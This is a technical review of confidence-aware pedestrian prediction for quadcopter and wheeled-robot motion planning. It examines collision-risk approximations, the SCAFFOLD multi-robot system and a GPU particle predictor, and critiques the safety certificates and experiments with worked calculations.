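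The example from the previous section shows how estimating confidence changes the planner's decisions. The person has just taken one step towards the only goal on the robot's list, and the planner examines a point a metre to her left, one second from now. With $\beta$ fixed at 10, the forecast gives a 0.003% probability that she will be there, so the planner accepts the point. Averaging the forecast over the robot's belief about $\beta$ raises the probability to 9%, and the planner rejects the point. If she then does step to the left, the averaged forecast for her next step gives each of the four neighbouring points at least 13%, so the planner rejects them all.

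The quadcopter replans after each new observation, while the tracking controller keeps it inside the box around the current plan. Neither helps if the forecast is confidently wrong. Bajcsy's dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), shows a case in which the forecast kept $\beta$ at 20 and the resulting plan led to a collision.

### From single moments to a whole path

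Fisac and colleagues set out to limit the probability of a collision at any time along the path, whereas Proposition 1 covers one moment. They write the whole-path probability, with the quadcopter anywhere in its box, as

$$P_{\text{coll}} = 1 - \prod_{\tau} P\big(x_H^{\tau} \notin \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R^{\tau}) \,\big|\, \text{she was outside the set at all earlier moments}\big) .$$

To evaluate this, the robot would need the probabilities of complete walks. An occupancy prediction only has her possible positions at each moment and doesn't record which position at one moment leads to which position at the next. Fisac and colleagues therefore replace the product with the largest single-moment probability:

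$$P_{\text{coll}} \approx \max_{\tau} P\big(x_H^{\tau} \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R^{\tau})\big) .$$

This is a lower bound, because the chance that she is in the set at some moment can't be smaller than the chance at the riskiest moment. The overall chance can be much larger, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic.

Suppose the robot considers 100 equally likely walks, and exactly one of them is inside the rectangle at each of 20 moments. The risk over the whole path is 1% if it is the same walk every time, and 20% if it is a different walk every time. The planner accepts both paths because the probability at each moment is 1% in both cases. If the moments were independent, the risk over the whole path would be $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%.

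Fisac and colleagues reject the assumption of independence as unrealistic and too conservative, because people move continuously and someone clear of the robot now is likely to be clear of it a moment later. The objection is fair, but this correlation doesn't bring the risk down to 1%. Suppose the quadcopter hovers, and a person may walk through its half-metre rectangle at some unknown time. At 1 metre per second, she is inside for half a second, which covers five moments if they are 0.1 seconds apart. The risk over 20 moments is then just under 5%, well below the 18.2% under independence but almost five times the 1% approximation.

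| Estimate of the risk over two seconds | 20 moments, 0.1 s apart | 40 moments, 0.05 s apart |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single moment | 1% | 1% |
| Independent moments | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Sum of all moments | 20% | 40% |
| Actual risk in the hovering example | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The sum in the third row is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It never underestimates the risk, which is useful for a guarantee, but *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes how it grows simply because the planner checks the same flight more often. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) explains that a planner can keep the sum within the limit by dividing the allowed risk equally across moments and obstacles. With 20 moments and one person, a 1% limit leaves 0.05% for each moment. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) warns that overestimated risks can leave the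 planner without any feasible path and freeze the robot.

*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) also favors applying the limit to each configuration separately, arguing that adding or multiplying the risks along a path tends to be overly conservative. This choice is defensible as long as nobody reads the limit as the risk of the whole flight. A path with a 1% risk at its riskiest moment and almost none elsewhere passes the same test as one with a 1% risk at every moment.

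Several methods fall between using the largest collision probability at any moment and summing the probabilities over all moments. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) keeps the sum but reallocates the allowed risk among the points of the path. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) accounts for the dependence between moments and obtains upper bounds considerably tighter than the union bound. It also derives lower bounds, which show how much the upper bounds may overestimate the risk. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) models the risk over continuous time instead of adding up the risks at separate moments.

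The 2021 bounds use the joint distribution of the robot's entire trajectory. To apply the same approach to a person, a robot would need to forecast the person's entire path. It could simulate many such paths and count how many collide with the quadcopter at any point, but this would take more computation.

### When replanning helps

Fisac and colleagues defend their optimistic approximation by arguing that the robot replans whenever a new forecast arrives, so if it has underestimated the risk, the estimate will rise before an actual collision and the robot will change course. This argument is strong for distant risks. If the danger is five seconds ahead, the robot will observe the person many more times before then, and most of the walks that might have led to a collision will drop out of the forecast.

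It is weaker for a robot that flies at a quarter of walking speed. If the person turns and walks straight at the quadcopter, it has to move its half-metre rectangle a quarter of a metre sideways to be sure of missing her, which takes one second. Even if it backs away at the same time, she gains 0.75 metres on it. If she was less than a metre away when she turned, no new plan can guarantee that the two stay apart. Flying higher doesn't help, because being above her also counts as a collision.

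The positions from which it is too late to escape form a backward reachable set, so engineers could compute them with the same tool that produces the tracking error bound. The threshold rule doesn't keep the quadcopter out of this set. When the robot's confidence is high, the forecast can assign almost no probability to points less than a metre to the side of the person's expected path, so the planner accepts them.

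Replanning also can't remove an immediate risk. A 1% risk of collision in the next tenth of a second will have passed before the robot can observe the person again and move away. The quadcopter may accept many such risks on its slow flight across the room. Replanning doesn't help with a destination hidden behind a known goal either, since each new forecast repeats the same mistake.

### What the certificate assumes

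Fisac and colleagues call the result a "quantitative, probabilistic safety certificate" in the abstract of the 2018 paper, and in the introduction they promise paths that are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability", but their proofs support a narrower claim.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The quadcopter stays in the box around its plan | Proved | An accurate flight model, wind within the assumed limits, a controller that reacts in time |
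| At any one moment, the collision probability is at most the forecast probability in the rectangle | Proved | The first claim, a calibrated forecast, accurate sensing |
| The risk of the whole path is close to that of its riskiest moment | Approximation that errs on the low side | Strong dependence between moments, or replanning early enough |
| The planner always finds an acceptable path | Not proved | The room, the person and the width of the forecast |

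Calibration is the most demanding of these conditions. A forecast is calibrated if, when it gives a place a 1% probability, the person turns up there about one time in a hundred. Re-estimating $\beta$ makes a forecast less confident after surprising steps, but that alone doesn't make it calibrated. Fisac and colleagues say that any safety guarantee depends on the model behind it.

The wind and the sensors are easier to check. If a gust exceeds the assumed limit, the quadcopter can leave its box, and the proof no longer applies. An error in the person's measured position has a similar effect. If the measurement can be off by 10 centimetres in any direction, the half-metre rectangle should be 70 centimetres wide, which nearly doubles its area. The researchers measured positions about 235 times per second with a motion-capture system, and note that a more realistic setting would need other sensors,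 such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

The lack of a guaranteed path matters more with people than with static obstacles. If a quadcopter finds no acceptable path around a wall, it can hover inside its tracking error box while it keeps searching. For static obstacles, Herbert and colleagues calculate that the robot must be able to see at least twice the tracking error bound plus the longest step the planner can make in one cycle. This distance was about 1.7 metres in their simulation, where the virtual sensor had a range of 2 metres. Hovering does not offer the same safety when a person is walking towards the robot and, as the 2018 paper assumes, expects it to get out of her way.

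## Recorded walks with an unseen obstacle and an unknown goal

In June 2018, Fisac and colleagues presented their method at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Pittsburgh, along with a test on recorded human walks. An infrared motion-capture system recorded 16 people walking through three settings, for a total of 48 walks. A simulated quadcopter had to reach a fixed destination while the simulator replayed one of the walks in the same space.

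In the first setting, the person walked straight to a goal on the robot's list of possible goals. The second had the same start and goal, but a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about lay in the person's path. In the third, the person walked a triangle, going to one listed goal, then another, then back to the starting point, which was not on the list.

Fisac and colleagues compared three versions of the robot. The first estimated $\beta$ while it flew. The second fixed $\beta$ at 0.05, so it hardly relied on its model of the person. The third fixed $\beta$ at 10, so it relied on the model whatever the person did. All three used the same planner, with its 1% threshold, and the same FaSTrack controller. Each version flew against every walk, for 144 flights in total, so any difference between the versions came from their forecasts.

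As a proxy for safety, the researchers measured the shortest horizontal distance between the person and the quadcopter during each flight. They also measured how long the quadcopter took to arrive, and for each walk they subtracted the time of each fixed-$\beta$ robot from the time of the robot that estimated $\beta$. In their box plots of the results, each box covers the middle half of the walks in a setting.

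### When the model was complete

With no spill and a known goal, the three robots performed about equally well on both measures. The robot that estimated $\beta$ started out unsure of its model and became confident as the person kept walking straight to the goal. Fisac and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence does no harm when the model is good enough.

The researchers had expected the robot that always had low confidence in its model to be as safe as the others but slower. It wasn't slower, probably because the room and the routes left so much space that caution didn't delay it. This weakens their conclusion somewhat, because a setting like that can't show whether the adaptive robot's brief uncertainty would slow it down in a tighter space.

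### When there was a coffee spill

At the spill, the robot that estimated $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while both fixed-$\beta$ robots came closer. It also reached its destination sooner than they did.

The high-confidence robot came close to the person because its forecast gave almost no probability to the person stepping aside. In a figure caption, Fisac and colleagues describe this robot as refusing to change course.

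Its slower flights are harder to explain, because a robot that flies straight past people should be quick. Fisac and colleagues give no reason, but the robot may have had to correct its mistakes late. At 0.25 metres per second, backing away half a metre and returning takes four seconds, whereas a slight detour that starts early may take less than one.

The adaptive robot got more or less warning depending on how people walked around the spill. Suppose the goal is 3 metres ahead and the robot observes one-metre steps. With $\beta$ at 10, a step at a right angle to the line gets about one 110,000th of the weight of a step straight ahead, so one such step is enough to destroy the robot's confidence. A step 30 degrees off the line gets 15% of the weight of a straight one. Someone who sees the spill early and curves around it therefore looks almost like someone walking straight to the goal, at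 least for the first step or two.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) computes how soon a robot could become 90% sure that a person is behaving in a way its model doesn't cover. The robot uses just two values of $\beta$, 0 for low confidence and 1 for high, and starts with both equally likely. The analysis covers 1,010 starting positions of the person. It gives the minimum detection time for each, so detection would take longer if the person's movements were less revealing.

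### Why low confidence didn't keep the robot farther away

The low-confidence robot's failure is more interesting because, in the measurements, it came closer to the person than the adaptive robot did. It treated the person as unpredictable throughout, so it should have kept the largest distance, and according to the same figure caption, it made large detours to accommodate the person. Fisac and colleagues call the combined gain in safety and speed "particularly interesting" but don't explain why low confidence performed worse. The explanations below are inferences from the model.

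The most likely one is that the low-confidence forecast stays near the person's current position, because random steps spread out only with the square root of time. Suppose the forecast is roughly bell-shaped, with variance $\sigma^2$ along each axis. Let $A$ be the area of the collision rectangle and $p$ the collision threshold. Approximating the probability in the rectangle by its area times the density at its centre, the planner rejects points up to a distance $r$ from the person's current position, where

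$$r^2 = 2\sigma^2 \ln \frac{A}{2\pi\sigma^2 p} .$$

As the forecast widens, $r$ first grows and then shrinks again. The largest value it can ever have is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{\pi e p}} .$$

For a half-metre square and a threshold of 1%, this distance is about 1.7 metres. A forecast of this shape never makes the robot reject a point farther away than that, no matter how unsure the robot is or how far ahead it looks. Someone walking at 1 metre per second leaves this circle in less than two seconds.

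So the low-confidence robot can make a large detour and still get too close to the person. It avoids a wide circle around the person's current position, but the person may be heading for the free floor beyond it. The circle moves after each new observation, but the quadcopter flies at only a quarter of the person's speed, so it may not get out of the way in time.

The adaptive robot had an advantage because people at the spill were still walking to a known goal. Once they had passed the spill, their steps fitted the model again. As the robot's confidence recovered, its forecast moved ahead of them along their actual path. The low-confidence robot never used this information.

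A second possibility is that the low-confidence robot sometimes ran out of acceptable paths. If a person stands in the middle of the 3.66-metre room, the circle of radius 1.7 metres around them covers about two-thirds of the floor. The person may then walk straight at a quadcopter waiting in the remaining space, and won't step aside for it because the walk is a recording.

Both explanations should also apply to the first setting, where people walked purposefully too, but there the low-confidence robot kept about as much distance as the others. Perhaps the detour around the spill took people closer to the quadcopter's route, so a poor forecast mattered only in the second setting. Testing this would require comparing the routes in both settings and checking how often each planner failed to find a path.

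### When the last goal was unknown

In the third setting, only the first two legs of the triangle fitted the robot's model. The adaptive robot arrived several seconds earlier than both fixed-$\beta$ robots, and the shortest distances to the human were similar for all three.

A calculation shows why the last leg looked odd to the robot. Suppose the triangle has three equal sides of 3 metres. The person is at the second goal and takes a one-metre step towards the start. The only other place on the robot's list is the first goal, which lies 60 degrees off that direction. With $\beta$ at 10, the step gets about 0.16% of the weight of a step aimed at the first goal. (The second goal can't explain the walk for long either, because each further step leads away from it.)

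The time saved is plausible for a robot that can change its confidence during a flight. On the first two legs, this robot could use a narrow forecast and pass close to the predicted path, while the low-confidence robot had to avoid a wide area the whole time. On the last leg, the high-confidence robot may have avoided routes back to the known goals, although the person wasn't taking them. Fisac and colleagues don't separate these effects, so this explanation is also an inference.

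They conclude that estimating $\beta$ made flights safer and more efficient for both unmodelled obstacles and unmodelled goals. For goals, their measurements support only the gain in efficiency. The adaptive robot was faster without coming closer to people, but it wasn't measurably safer.

The measure may have hidden a difference. Each flight contributes one distance, the smallest over all three legs. If a quadcopter came within 60 centimetres of the person on the first leg and within 80 on the last, only the 60 counts, so a better forecast on the last leg would not change the result. Since two of the three legs fitted the model, this could easily have happened. Reporting the smallest distance on the last leg separately would have tested the effect of the unknown goal more directly.

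### What replayed walks leave out

A replayed person follows the recording whatever the quadcopter does, so the experiment couldn't test the 2018 method's assumption that people don't react to the robot. Real people might step out of the way, which would increase the distances, or dodge to the same side as the robot, which would reduce them.

Fisac and colleagues chose two extreme fixed values to show the typical failures at either end, but an engineer picking one value would probably choose something in between. In the four-direction example near the start, a sidestep had a probability of 18% with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so the planner would have kept clear of the floor beside the person without estimating $\beta$. The experiment shows that adapting $\beta$ can beat two bad fixed values, but it is still unclear whether it beats the best one. A comparison with $\beta$ fixed at 0.5, 1 and 2 on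 the same 48 walks would have been a harder test.

The shortest distance is also an imperfect measure of safety. Passing at 1 metre instead of 1.5 looks worse in the box plots, although neither pass is a collision. The measure doesn't account for how long the quadcopter stayed close. But larger distances leave more room for an error that the simulation didn't include, so the result at the spill is still evidence in favour of the method.

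Sixteen walks per setting are far too few to check a 1% limit on collisions. A robot that hit someone on one flight in six would still have about a 5% chance of completing 16 independent flights without a collision. Ruling out a collision rate above 1% with about 95% confidence would take about 300 collision-free flights. The experiment can compare typical distances, but it can't confirm that the forecasts were calibrated.

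Sensing was also much better than it would be in most buildings. The system took roughly 235 measurements per second, so a person walking at 1 metre per second would move only about 4 millimetres between measurements. Bajcsy and colleagues used the same kind of motion-capture system for their experiments with several people, and they state that robustness to sensor uncertainty is beyond the scope of their work.

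Poor sensing would affect $\beta$ as well as the size of the safety margin, because the robot infers a person's actions from changes in position. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings per second and one of them is 5 centimetres too far to the left. A person who walked 10 centimetres straight ahead then appears to have turned by about 27 degrees. A robot that doesn't allow for measurement error would treat this as evidence against its model. In a real building, bad sensors could therefore lower $\beta$ even when the person is walking directly to a known goal.

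### The flight around a real person

Fisac and colleagues also ran the system on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter, which flew around a person walking. They present the flight as a demonstration, without measurements and comparisons like those in the simulated test. It shows that the parts of the system can work together on real hardware to observe a person, update the forecast, find a path and steer the quadcopter along it in real time.

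The person in this flight could see the robot and respond to it, unlike a person in a replayed recording, but one successful flight can't show how much the person's own caution contributed to its success. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* also notes that robots in earlier demonstrations of this approach moved slowly because real-time prediction was slow. A slow robot gives everyone nearby more time to avoid it.

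### The journal version

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published the longer version of the work online in June 2019 and in the March 2020 issue of the *International Journal of Robotics Research*. This version adds an extensive analysis of the method's safety properties, based on a connection to reachability analysis, and ends by demonstrating a small quadcopter sharing a space with a pedestrian.

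The safety claim is also more careful than in 2018. The abstract of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describes the paths as collision-free with a high, user-specified probability, but only "to a good approximation". This wording fits the method better because the planner only approximates the risk of a whole path.

The connection to reachability follows from the noisily rational formula. Let $R_p(\tau)$ be the set of positions that the forecast gives a probability greater than $p$ at time $\tau$, and let $F(\tau)$ be the full forward reachable set. For any smaller threshold $q < p$,

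$$R_p(\tau) \subseteq R_q(\tau) \subseteq F(\tau) .$$

Lowering the threshold $p$ can only add positions to the set $R_p(\tau)$. On a grid of cells, if $\beta$ is finite, this set equals all of $F(\tau)$ once $p$ is low enough. In a 2019 workshop talk on this work, Bajcsy illustrated the relation with the disc a person can reach in one second, alongside collision probabilities ranging from well above zero down towards zero.

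By lowering the threshold, a designer can in principle move gradually from a probabilistic planner to one that guards against everything, but the threshold may have to be extremely low. In the four-direction model with $\beta$ at zero, ten steps straight ahead have a probability of one in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million. A planner would need a threshold below that to avoid the place where this walk ends, and it would then also have to avoid every other place the person could reach in ten steps.

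## Several people at once, from two quadcopters to a GPU predictor

Predicting several people is hard because they react to each other. They step aside, slow down and walk in pairs. A forecast that accounts for this has to give a probability to every combination of their positions. In the slides for Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 1,000 possibilities per agent produce a million combinations for two agents, a billion for three and a trillion for four.

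In a May 2019 conference paper, Bajcsy and colleagues present SCAFFOLD, a system that avoids this growth by forecasting each person separately. In its largest simulation, people crossed an area of 25 by 20 metres, which the predictor divided into 8,000 cells, each 25 centimetres wide. Separate forecasts for ten people need 80,000 probabilities for each future moment, whereas a joint forecast would need about $10^{39}$.

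### What separate forecasts leave out

Suppose two people are 4 metres apart, each walking at 1 metre per second towards a goal behind the other. If the robot is confident in its model and forecasts each person separately, it predicts that both will be on the same spot in two seconds. At least one of them will step aside, but neither forecast gives that step much probability.

SCAFFOLD relies on the estimate of $\beta$ to make up for this. When a person sidesteps, the robot becomes less confident in its model of her, so the forecast of her motion widens and the robots keep farther away. Bajcsy and colleagues hypothesize that forecasts will become more uncertain whenever interactions between people matter. The approach is attractive because one mechanism handles both a coffee spill and an oncoming pedestrian without a model of either.

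The weakness is that $\beta$ drops only once the sidestep has begun, whereas a model of how people make way for each other could predict it beforehand. By the time $\beta$ drops, a robot may already be flying through the space she is stepping into. It can still avoid her if it has plenty of room, but may not be able to in a narrow corridor.

### Adding up the risk over people

For each point on a path, the planner calculates the probability $p_i$ that person $i$ will be close enough to collide with the robot, allowing for its tracking error. It then combines the results for all $N$ people:

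$$P(\text{collision with anyone}) \approx 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i) .$$

Each factor is the probability that the robot misses one person. If the people move independently, the product is the probability that it misses them all. If two people each have a 0.6% chance of being in the way, either alone would fall below the 1% threshold of the 2018 system. But the probability of hitting at least one of them is $1 - 0.994^2$, or about 1.2%, so the planner rejects the point. With ten people equally close, each could have at most about a 0.1% chance of being in the way for the total to stay within the threshold.

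The exact formula replaces each factor with the probability that the robot misses that person given that it has missed all the previous ones. Calculating this requires the joint forecast, so SCAFFOLD assumes independence instead. The assumption is false for a couple walking arm in arm, but in the example it can underestimate the risk only slightly. The independence formula gives 1.196%, and the union bound puts the risk at no more than 1.2%. If the two people always enter the danger area together, the risk is only 0.6%. When the individual risks are small, the independence formula therefore gives a result close to the highest possible risk.

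The individual forecasts are a bigger problem. If both leave out a sidestep, the values of $p_i$ are wrong, and no way of combining them will correct the error.

Adding up risks also changes what happens when forecasts become very wide. In the 6-metre hall from the earlier example, one completely unpredictable person adds a risk of only 0.7% at each point, so the robot can fly anywhere. A second such person only doubles the danger at each point, to 1.4%, but that leaves the robot with nowhere to fly.

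SCAFFOLD adds up risks across people but not over time. Like the 2018 system, it rates a path by its riskiest moment.

### Robots in a fixed order

The number of combinations also multiplies when planning for several robots together. Bajcsy and colleagues use sequential trajectory planning, which gives every robot a fixed priority. The first robot plans around the people and static obstacles and ignores the other robots. It sends the others its planned path and its FaSTrack tracking error bound over a network. The second robot treats the space the first might occupy as a moving obstacle, the third avoids the first two, and so on. Each robot replans as often as it can, which in the experiments was every 50 to 300 milliseconds.

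This makes the calculation manageable, but a high-priority robot never makes way for a lower-priority one. Even if the first quadcopter could let the second through by moving 10 centimetres, the second has to wait or go around. The fleet may therefore take longer than necessary.

People also complicate the safety argument. When someone turns unexpectedly, the first robot replans, and its new path may cross the space the second robot is using. The second robot must then avoid both the person and the first robot. The paper lists recursive feasibility as future work. This is the guarantee that a robot with an acceptable plan now can still find one the next time it plans.

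The order also depends on reliable communication with little delay. If messages arrive late, engineers can enlarge each robot's tracking error bound to account for the delay, but this leaves less room for the other robots.

### Two volunteers and ten simulated pedestrians

For the hardware test, two Crazyflie quadcopters flew around two volunteers in a motion-capture laboratory. The researchers told the volunteers to walk to different places, and the volunteers had to move around each other where their routes crossed. SCAFFOLD predicted their motion two seconds ahead but did not model this interaction. As the volunteers passed each other, the forecasts widened, the quadcopters gave the volunteers more room, and one waited for a person to go by. Once the volunteers had separated, the forecasts narrowed again and the quadcopters completed their flights.

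This matches the hypothesis about $\beta$, but it comes from a single demonstration. The researchers report no distances and no flight with $\beta$ held fixed, so it is unclear how much the wider forecasts improved safety.

The laboratory was too small for a larger test, so the researchers simulated five quadcopters and ten pedestrians on part of the Berkeley campus. An artificial force pulled each pedestrian towards a goal, while other forces pushed them away from one another and from the robots. The predictor did not model the pushing forces. All five robots reached their goals within 98 seconds.

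The simulated people behaved in a way the model didn't cover, which makes this a relevant test of separate forecasts. But the same forces moved people out of the robots' way, so they also made collisions less likely. (The paper says that the interactions raised the estimates of $\beta$. According to its own formula, greater uncertainty means a lower $\beta$.)

Forecasting one person's motion took 0.15 seconds on average (with a spread of 0.06) on a desktop workstation. Planning for one robot took 0.23 seconds (with a spread of 0.16), and it took about as long for robots late in the order as for those early in it. Forecasting ten people one after another would take 1.5 seconds, three-quarters of the two seconds each forecast covers. Bajcsy and colleagues note that the forecasts can run in parallel and that they had not yet tried to speed them up. The robots' planning grid was also coarse,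 with points 1.5 metres apart.

### Adding speed and direction

In these systems, the model describes a person only by her position. *Human Navigational Intent Inference with Probabilistic and Optimal Approaches* (Agand, Taherahmadi and colleagues, 2022), from Simon Fraser University in Canada, adds her speed and the direction she is facing. Taherahmadi's master's thesis on the same project, *Probabilistic And Optimal Human Navigational Intent Prediction* (2022), gives the example of two people who start from the same place at different speeds. The faster one is more likely to be heading for the more distant goal, but a model that assumes a constant speed can't use this clue.

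Speed could also help the robot recognise when someone is heading for a destination hidden behind a known goal. The thesis assumes that people stop at their goals and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. Someone walking at 1 metre per second then needs at least half a metre to stop. If she is still walking at that speed less than half a metre from the goal, she can't stop there, and the robot can notice this before she walks past.

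The new model scores a step by how soon it would bring the person to her goal. The program calculates the shortest arrival time from every state by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation in advance for one goal, then shifts and rotates the result to fit any other. If she needs $K$ more time steps of length $h$, the value of her state is

$$Q = -h \sum_{\tau=0}^{K} \gamma^{\tau} .$$

The parameter $\gamma$, which Taherahmadi calls farsightedness, determines how much distant goals influence her next action. Suppose the goal is 50 time steps away, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and $\beta$ is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that saves one time step is about 3.4 times as likely as one that doesn't. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is only 1% more likely, so the model predicts that she will walk almost at random until she gets closer. The robot estimates $\gamma$ as well as $\beta$ and the goal.

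A four-dimensional grid is too large for real-time forecasts, so the researchers replaced it with particles, which are randomly drawn examples that together approximate a probability distribution. They used 200 for the person's next state and 50 for her goal. The goal particles drift at random while the model fits, and the program scatters them again when the model stops fitting. The robot can therefore search for goals beyond a fixed list of destinations, which directly addresses the problem of a misspecified goal set.

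The accuracy results are mixed. On recorded indoor walks, the particle version's error 0.2 seconds ahead was about 2.3 centimetres per axis, compared with 3.2 to 3.7 centimetres for the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. On simulated walks, it did worse than the older method at 0.2 seconds but better at 0.6 seconds, where its error was about 0.85 metres per axis against 1.4 to 1.5. The simulated people followed the same kind of model that the predictor assumes, which favours the predictor. An error of 0.85 metres is more than someone walking at 1 metre per second covers in 0.6 seconds. Unless the simulated people moved much faster than that, predicting that they would stand still would have been more accurate.

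Taherahmadi describes the predictions as real-time, but *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* states that the approach could not run in real time. The thesis reports prediction errors but no running times, so it doesn't show which description is correct. Mo Chen supervised the thesis and co-authored both papers.

### Replacing the grid with 8,192 walkers

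Michael Lu, Minh Bui, Xubo Lyu and Chen published the later paper in March 2026. They returned to the simpler model, in which a person's state is her position, and used many more particles.

Forecasting on a grid is slow because the program has to evaluate many combinations for every cell the person might be in. Lu and colleagues' timing test has five values of $\beta$, ten goals and 96 possible actions, which makes 4,800 combinations per cell. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, that is up to 12 million combinations for each future time step. One of their robot tests has a finer grid and 21 goals, which raises the maximum to over 800 million. A program can skip the cells the person couldn't have reached yet, but more cells come within reach at every step.

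The particle method instead simulates 8,192 walkers, all starting where the person is now. The program draws a goal and a value of $\beta$ for each walker at the start, and these stay fixed. At every time step, it scores 96 actions for each walker's goal and $\beta$, draws one using the noisily rational formula, and moves the walker. The share of walkers in a cell is the probability that the person will be there. This takes about 790,000 scores per time step, regardless of the number of goals or the grid's resolution.

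Walkers also keep their exact positions during the forecast, whereas a grid rounds them to the nearest cell at every step. Suppose the cells are 25 centimetres wide and someone takes half-metre steps at 30 degrees to the grid's first axis. Each step moves her 43 centimetres along that axis, which the grid rounds to 50. After six steps, the forecast puts her 40 centimetres too far along it. The particle program puts the walkers on a grid only to show the planner where they are, so rounding errors don't build up.

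The number of walkers matters because a planner needs accurate estimates of rare events. An area with a 1% chance of containing the person holds about 82 of the 8,192 walkers, and chance variation will usually leave the estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 200 particles, the same area would hold two on average and none in 13% of forecasts. Two hundred particles may be enough to predict a person's average position, which is what Taherahmadi evaluated, but not to enforce a 1% limit.

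Someone walking at 1 metre per second can reach over 11,000 cells of a 5-centimetre grid within three seconds, so even 8,192 walkers leave many cells empty by chance, and a planner would treat those cells as safe. The program therefore spreads each walker's share slightly over the neighbouring cells.

### How much faster it is

Simulated walkers don't affect each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can move thousands of them at the same time. Lu and colleagues report that this makes prediction up to 300 times faster. They timed the same particle method in four ways for one person:

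| Seconds per forecast | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python, CPU | 0.130 | 2.493 |
| Compiled code, CPU | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Ordinary Python, GPU | 2.826 | 3.253 |
| Compiled code, GPU | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The 300-fold speedup compares the last row with the first at ten steps, and the first row is unoptimised Python, a poor choice for a fast robot. Compiling the code makes it run about 11 times faster on the CPU. Moving the compiled code to the GPU makes it about 29 times faster again at ten steps, or 7 times at two steps. Running uncompiled code on the GPU is the slowest of the four options.

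Computing forecasts 29 times faster still makes a practical difference. In the paper's example, a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second come towards each other. They get 55 centimetres closer if a forecast takes 0.229 seconds to compute, but only 2 centimetres closer if it takes 0.008 seconds. The shorter time allows about 125 forecasts per second, and it hardly changes with how far ahead the motion is predicted.

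The table doesn't include the grid method. Lu and colleagues say even their slow Python version would be much faster than a full calculation over all states. They don't measure this, but it is plausible given the number of combinations. SCAFFOLD's 0.15 seconds per person is about 19 times the GPU time, but the two were measured on different hardware, with different grids and goal sets.

### A robot among five people

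The researchers then tested the predictor with a wheeled robot, a Quanser QBot, in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. The robot visited a series of fixed points while people walked to randomly chosen goals. It had the list of possible goals but no information about which one each person was walking to. A camera mounted in the room located the people 30 times per second, and the predictor forecast their positions up to three seconds ahead.

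In the first experiment, five people walked among 21 goals. The program forecast all five people's motion 11 times per second, and the planner searched for a complete route 10 times per second. The robot moved at 0.7 metres per second on average. If the planner found no collision-free route within a tenth of a second, the robot continued on its previous one. This fallback is risky because the new forecasts may have made the old route unacceptable.

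The second experiment had two people, eight goals and a different kind of planner, a Model Predictive Path Integral controller. This controller starts from its current sequence of control commands $u$, adds random changes $\delta_i$ to produce many alternatives, and simulates where each would take the robot. It then averages the changes, giving more weight to those with a low cost $S_i$:

$$u^{*} = u + \frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/\lambda}\, \delta_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/\lambda}} .$$

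A smaller $\lambda$ puts more of the weight on the best alternatives. Averaging is fast, but when a person is straight ahead, passing on the left or right may be equally good, and the average of the two leads directly towards her. In practice, random sampling usually favours one side, and frequent replanning gives the controller more chances to settle on it.

With this controller, the robot replanned 30 times per second and reached its speed limit of 1.1 metres per second. The program made 45 forecasts per second for the two people while sharing the GPU with the controller. The camera delivered only 30 positions per second, so at least a third of those forecasts used no new position data. Faster sensing would therefore help more than faster prediction, and the spare computing time is more useful for forecasting more people or further ahead.

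### A looser limit on risk

Lu and colleagues' planners tolerate far more predicted risk than the 2018 system did.

| | SCAFFOLD | GPU predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Collision threshold | Set by the designer; 1% in the 2018 system it builds on | 10% |
| Above the threshold | The planner rejects the point | The planner adds a penalty of 1,000 to the cost |
| Several people | $1 - \prod(1 - p_i)$ | Largest probability in each cell |
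| Robot's tracking error | FaSTrack bound | No bound in the experiments |

The higher threshold limits how far a wide forecast can keep the robot from a person. With a half-metre collision area and a bell-shaped forecast, a 1% threshold can keep the robot at most about 1.7 metres from a person's current position, as calculated for the coffee-spill experiment. A 10% threshold can keep it at most about 54 centimetres away. The planner applies no penalty below the threshold, so at 10% it treats a 9% risk the same as no risk.

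Taking the largest probability in each cell makes this worse when several people might be in the same place. Suppose five people each have a 9% chance of being in the robot's way, and their forecasts cover the same cells in the same proportions. The maximum is still 9%, so the planner adds no penalty, while SCAFFOLD's formula gives almost 38%. The maximum is the lowest possible probability of meeting at least one person, although the paper describes it as representing the union of the probabilities. If the forecasts cover different cells, a planner that adds up the cells under the robot counts everyone, and the difference between the two methods largely disappears.

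Replacing the maximum with SCAFFOLD's product would take very little extra computation. It would also block more of the room, and lack of free space was already a problem in these experiments.

### Near-misses and missing comparisons

At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts of their motion covered most of the free floor. This is surprising with a 10% threshold, since a widely spread forecast rarely reaches 10% anywhere. The forecasts may have been concentrated along the routes to the goals, or the planner may have used a larger collision area than the half-metre square assumed above.

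The researchers solved the problem by changing the model for people who were standing still. When the camera detects that someone is stationary, the program gives fast movements a value of minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. This lets the robot use the floor around people who stay where they are, but the model can't predict that a standing person will set off quickly, so the robot has to wait for the camera to detect that she is moving. Lowering the probability of fast movements without setting it to zero would have been safer.

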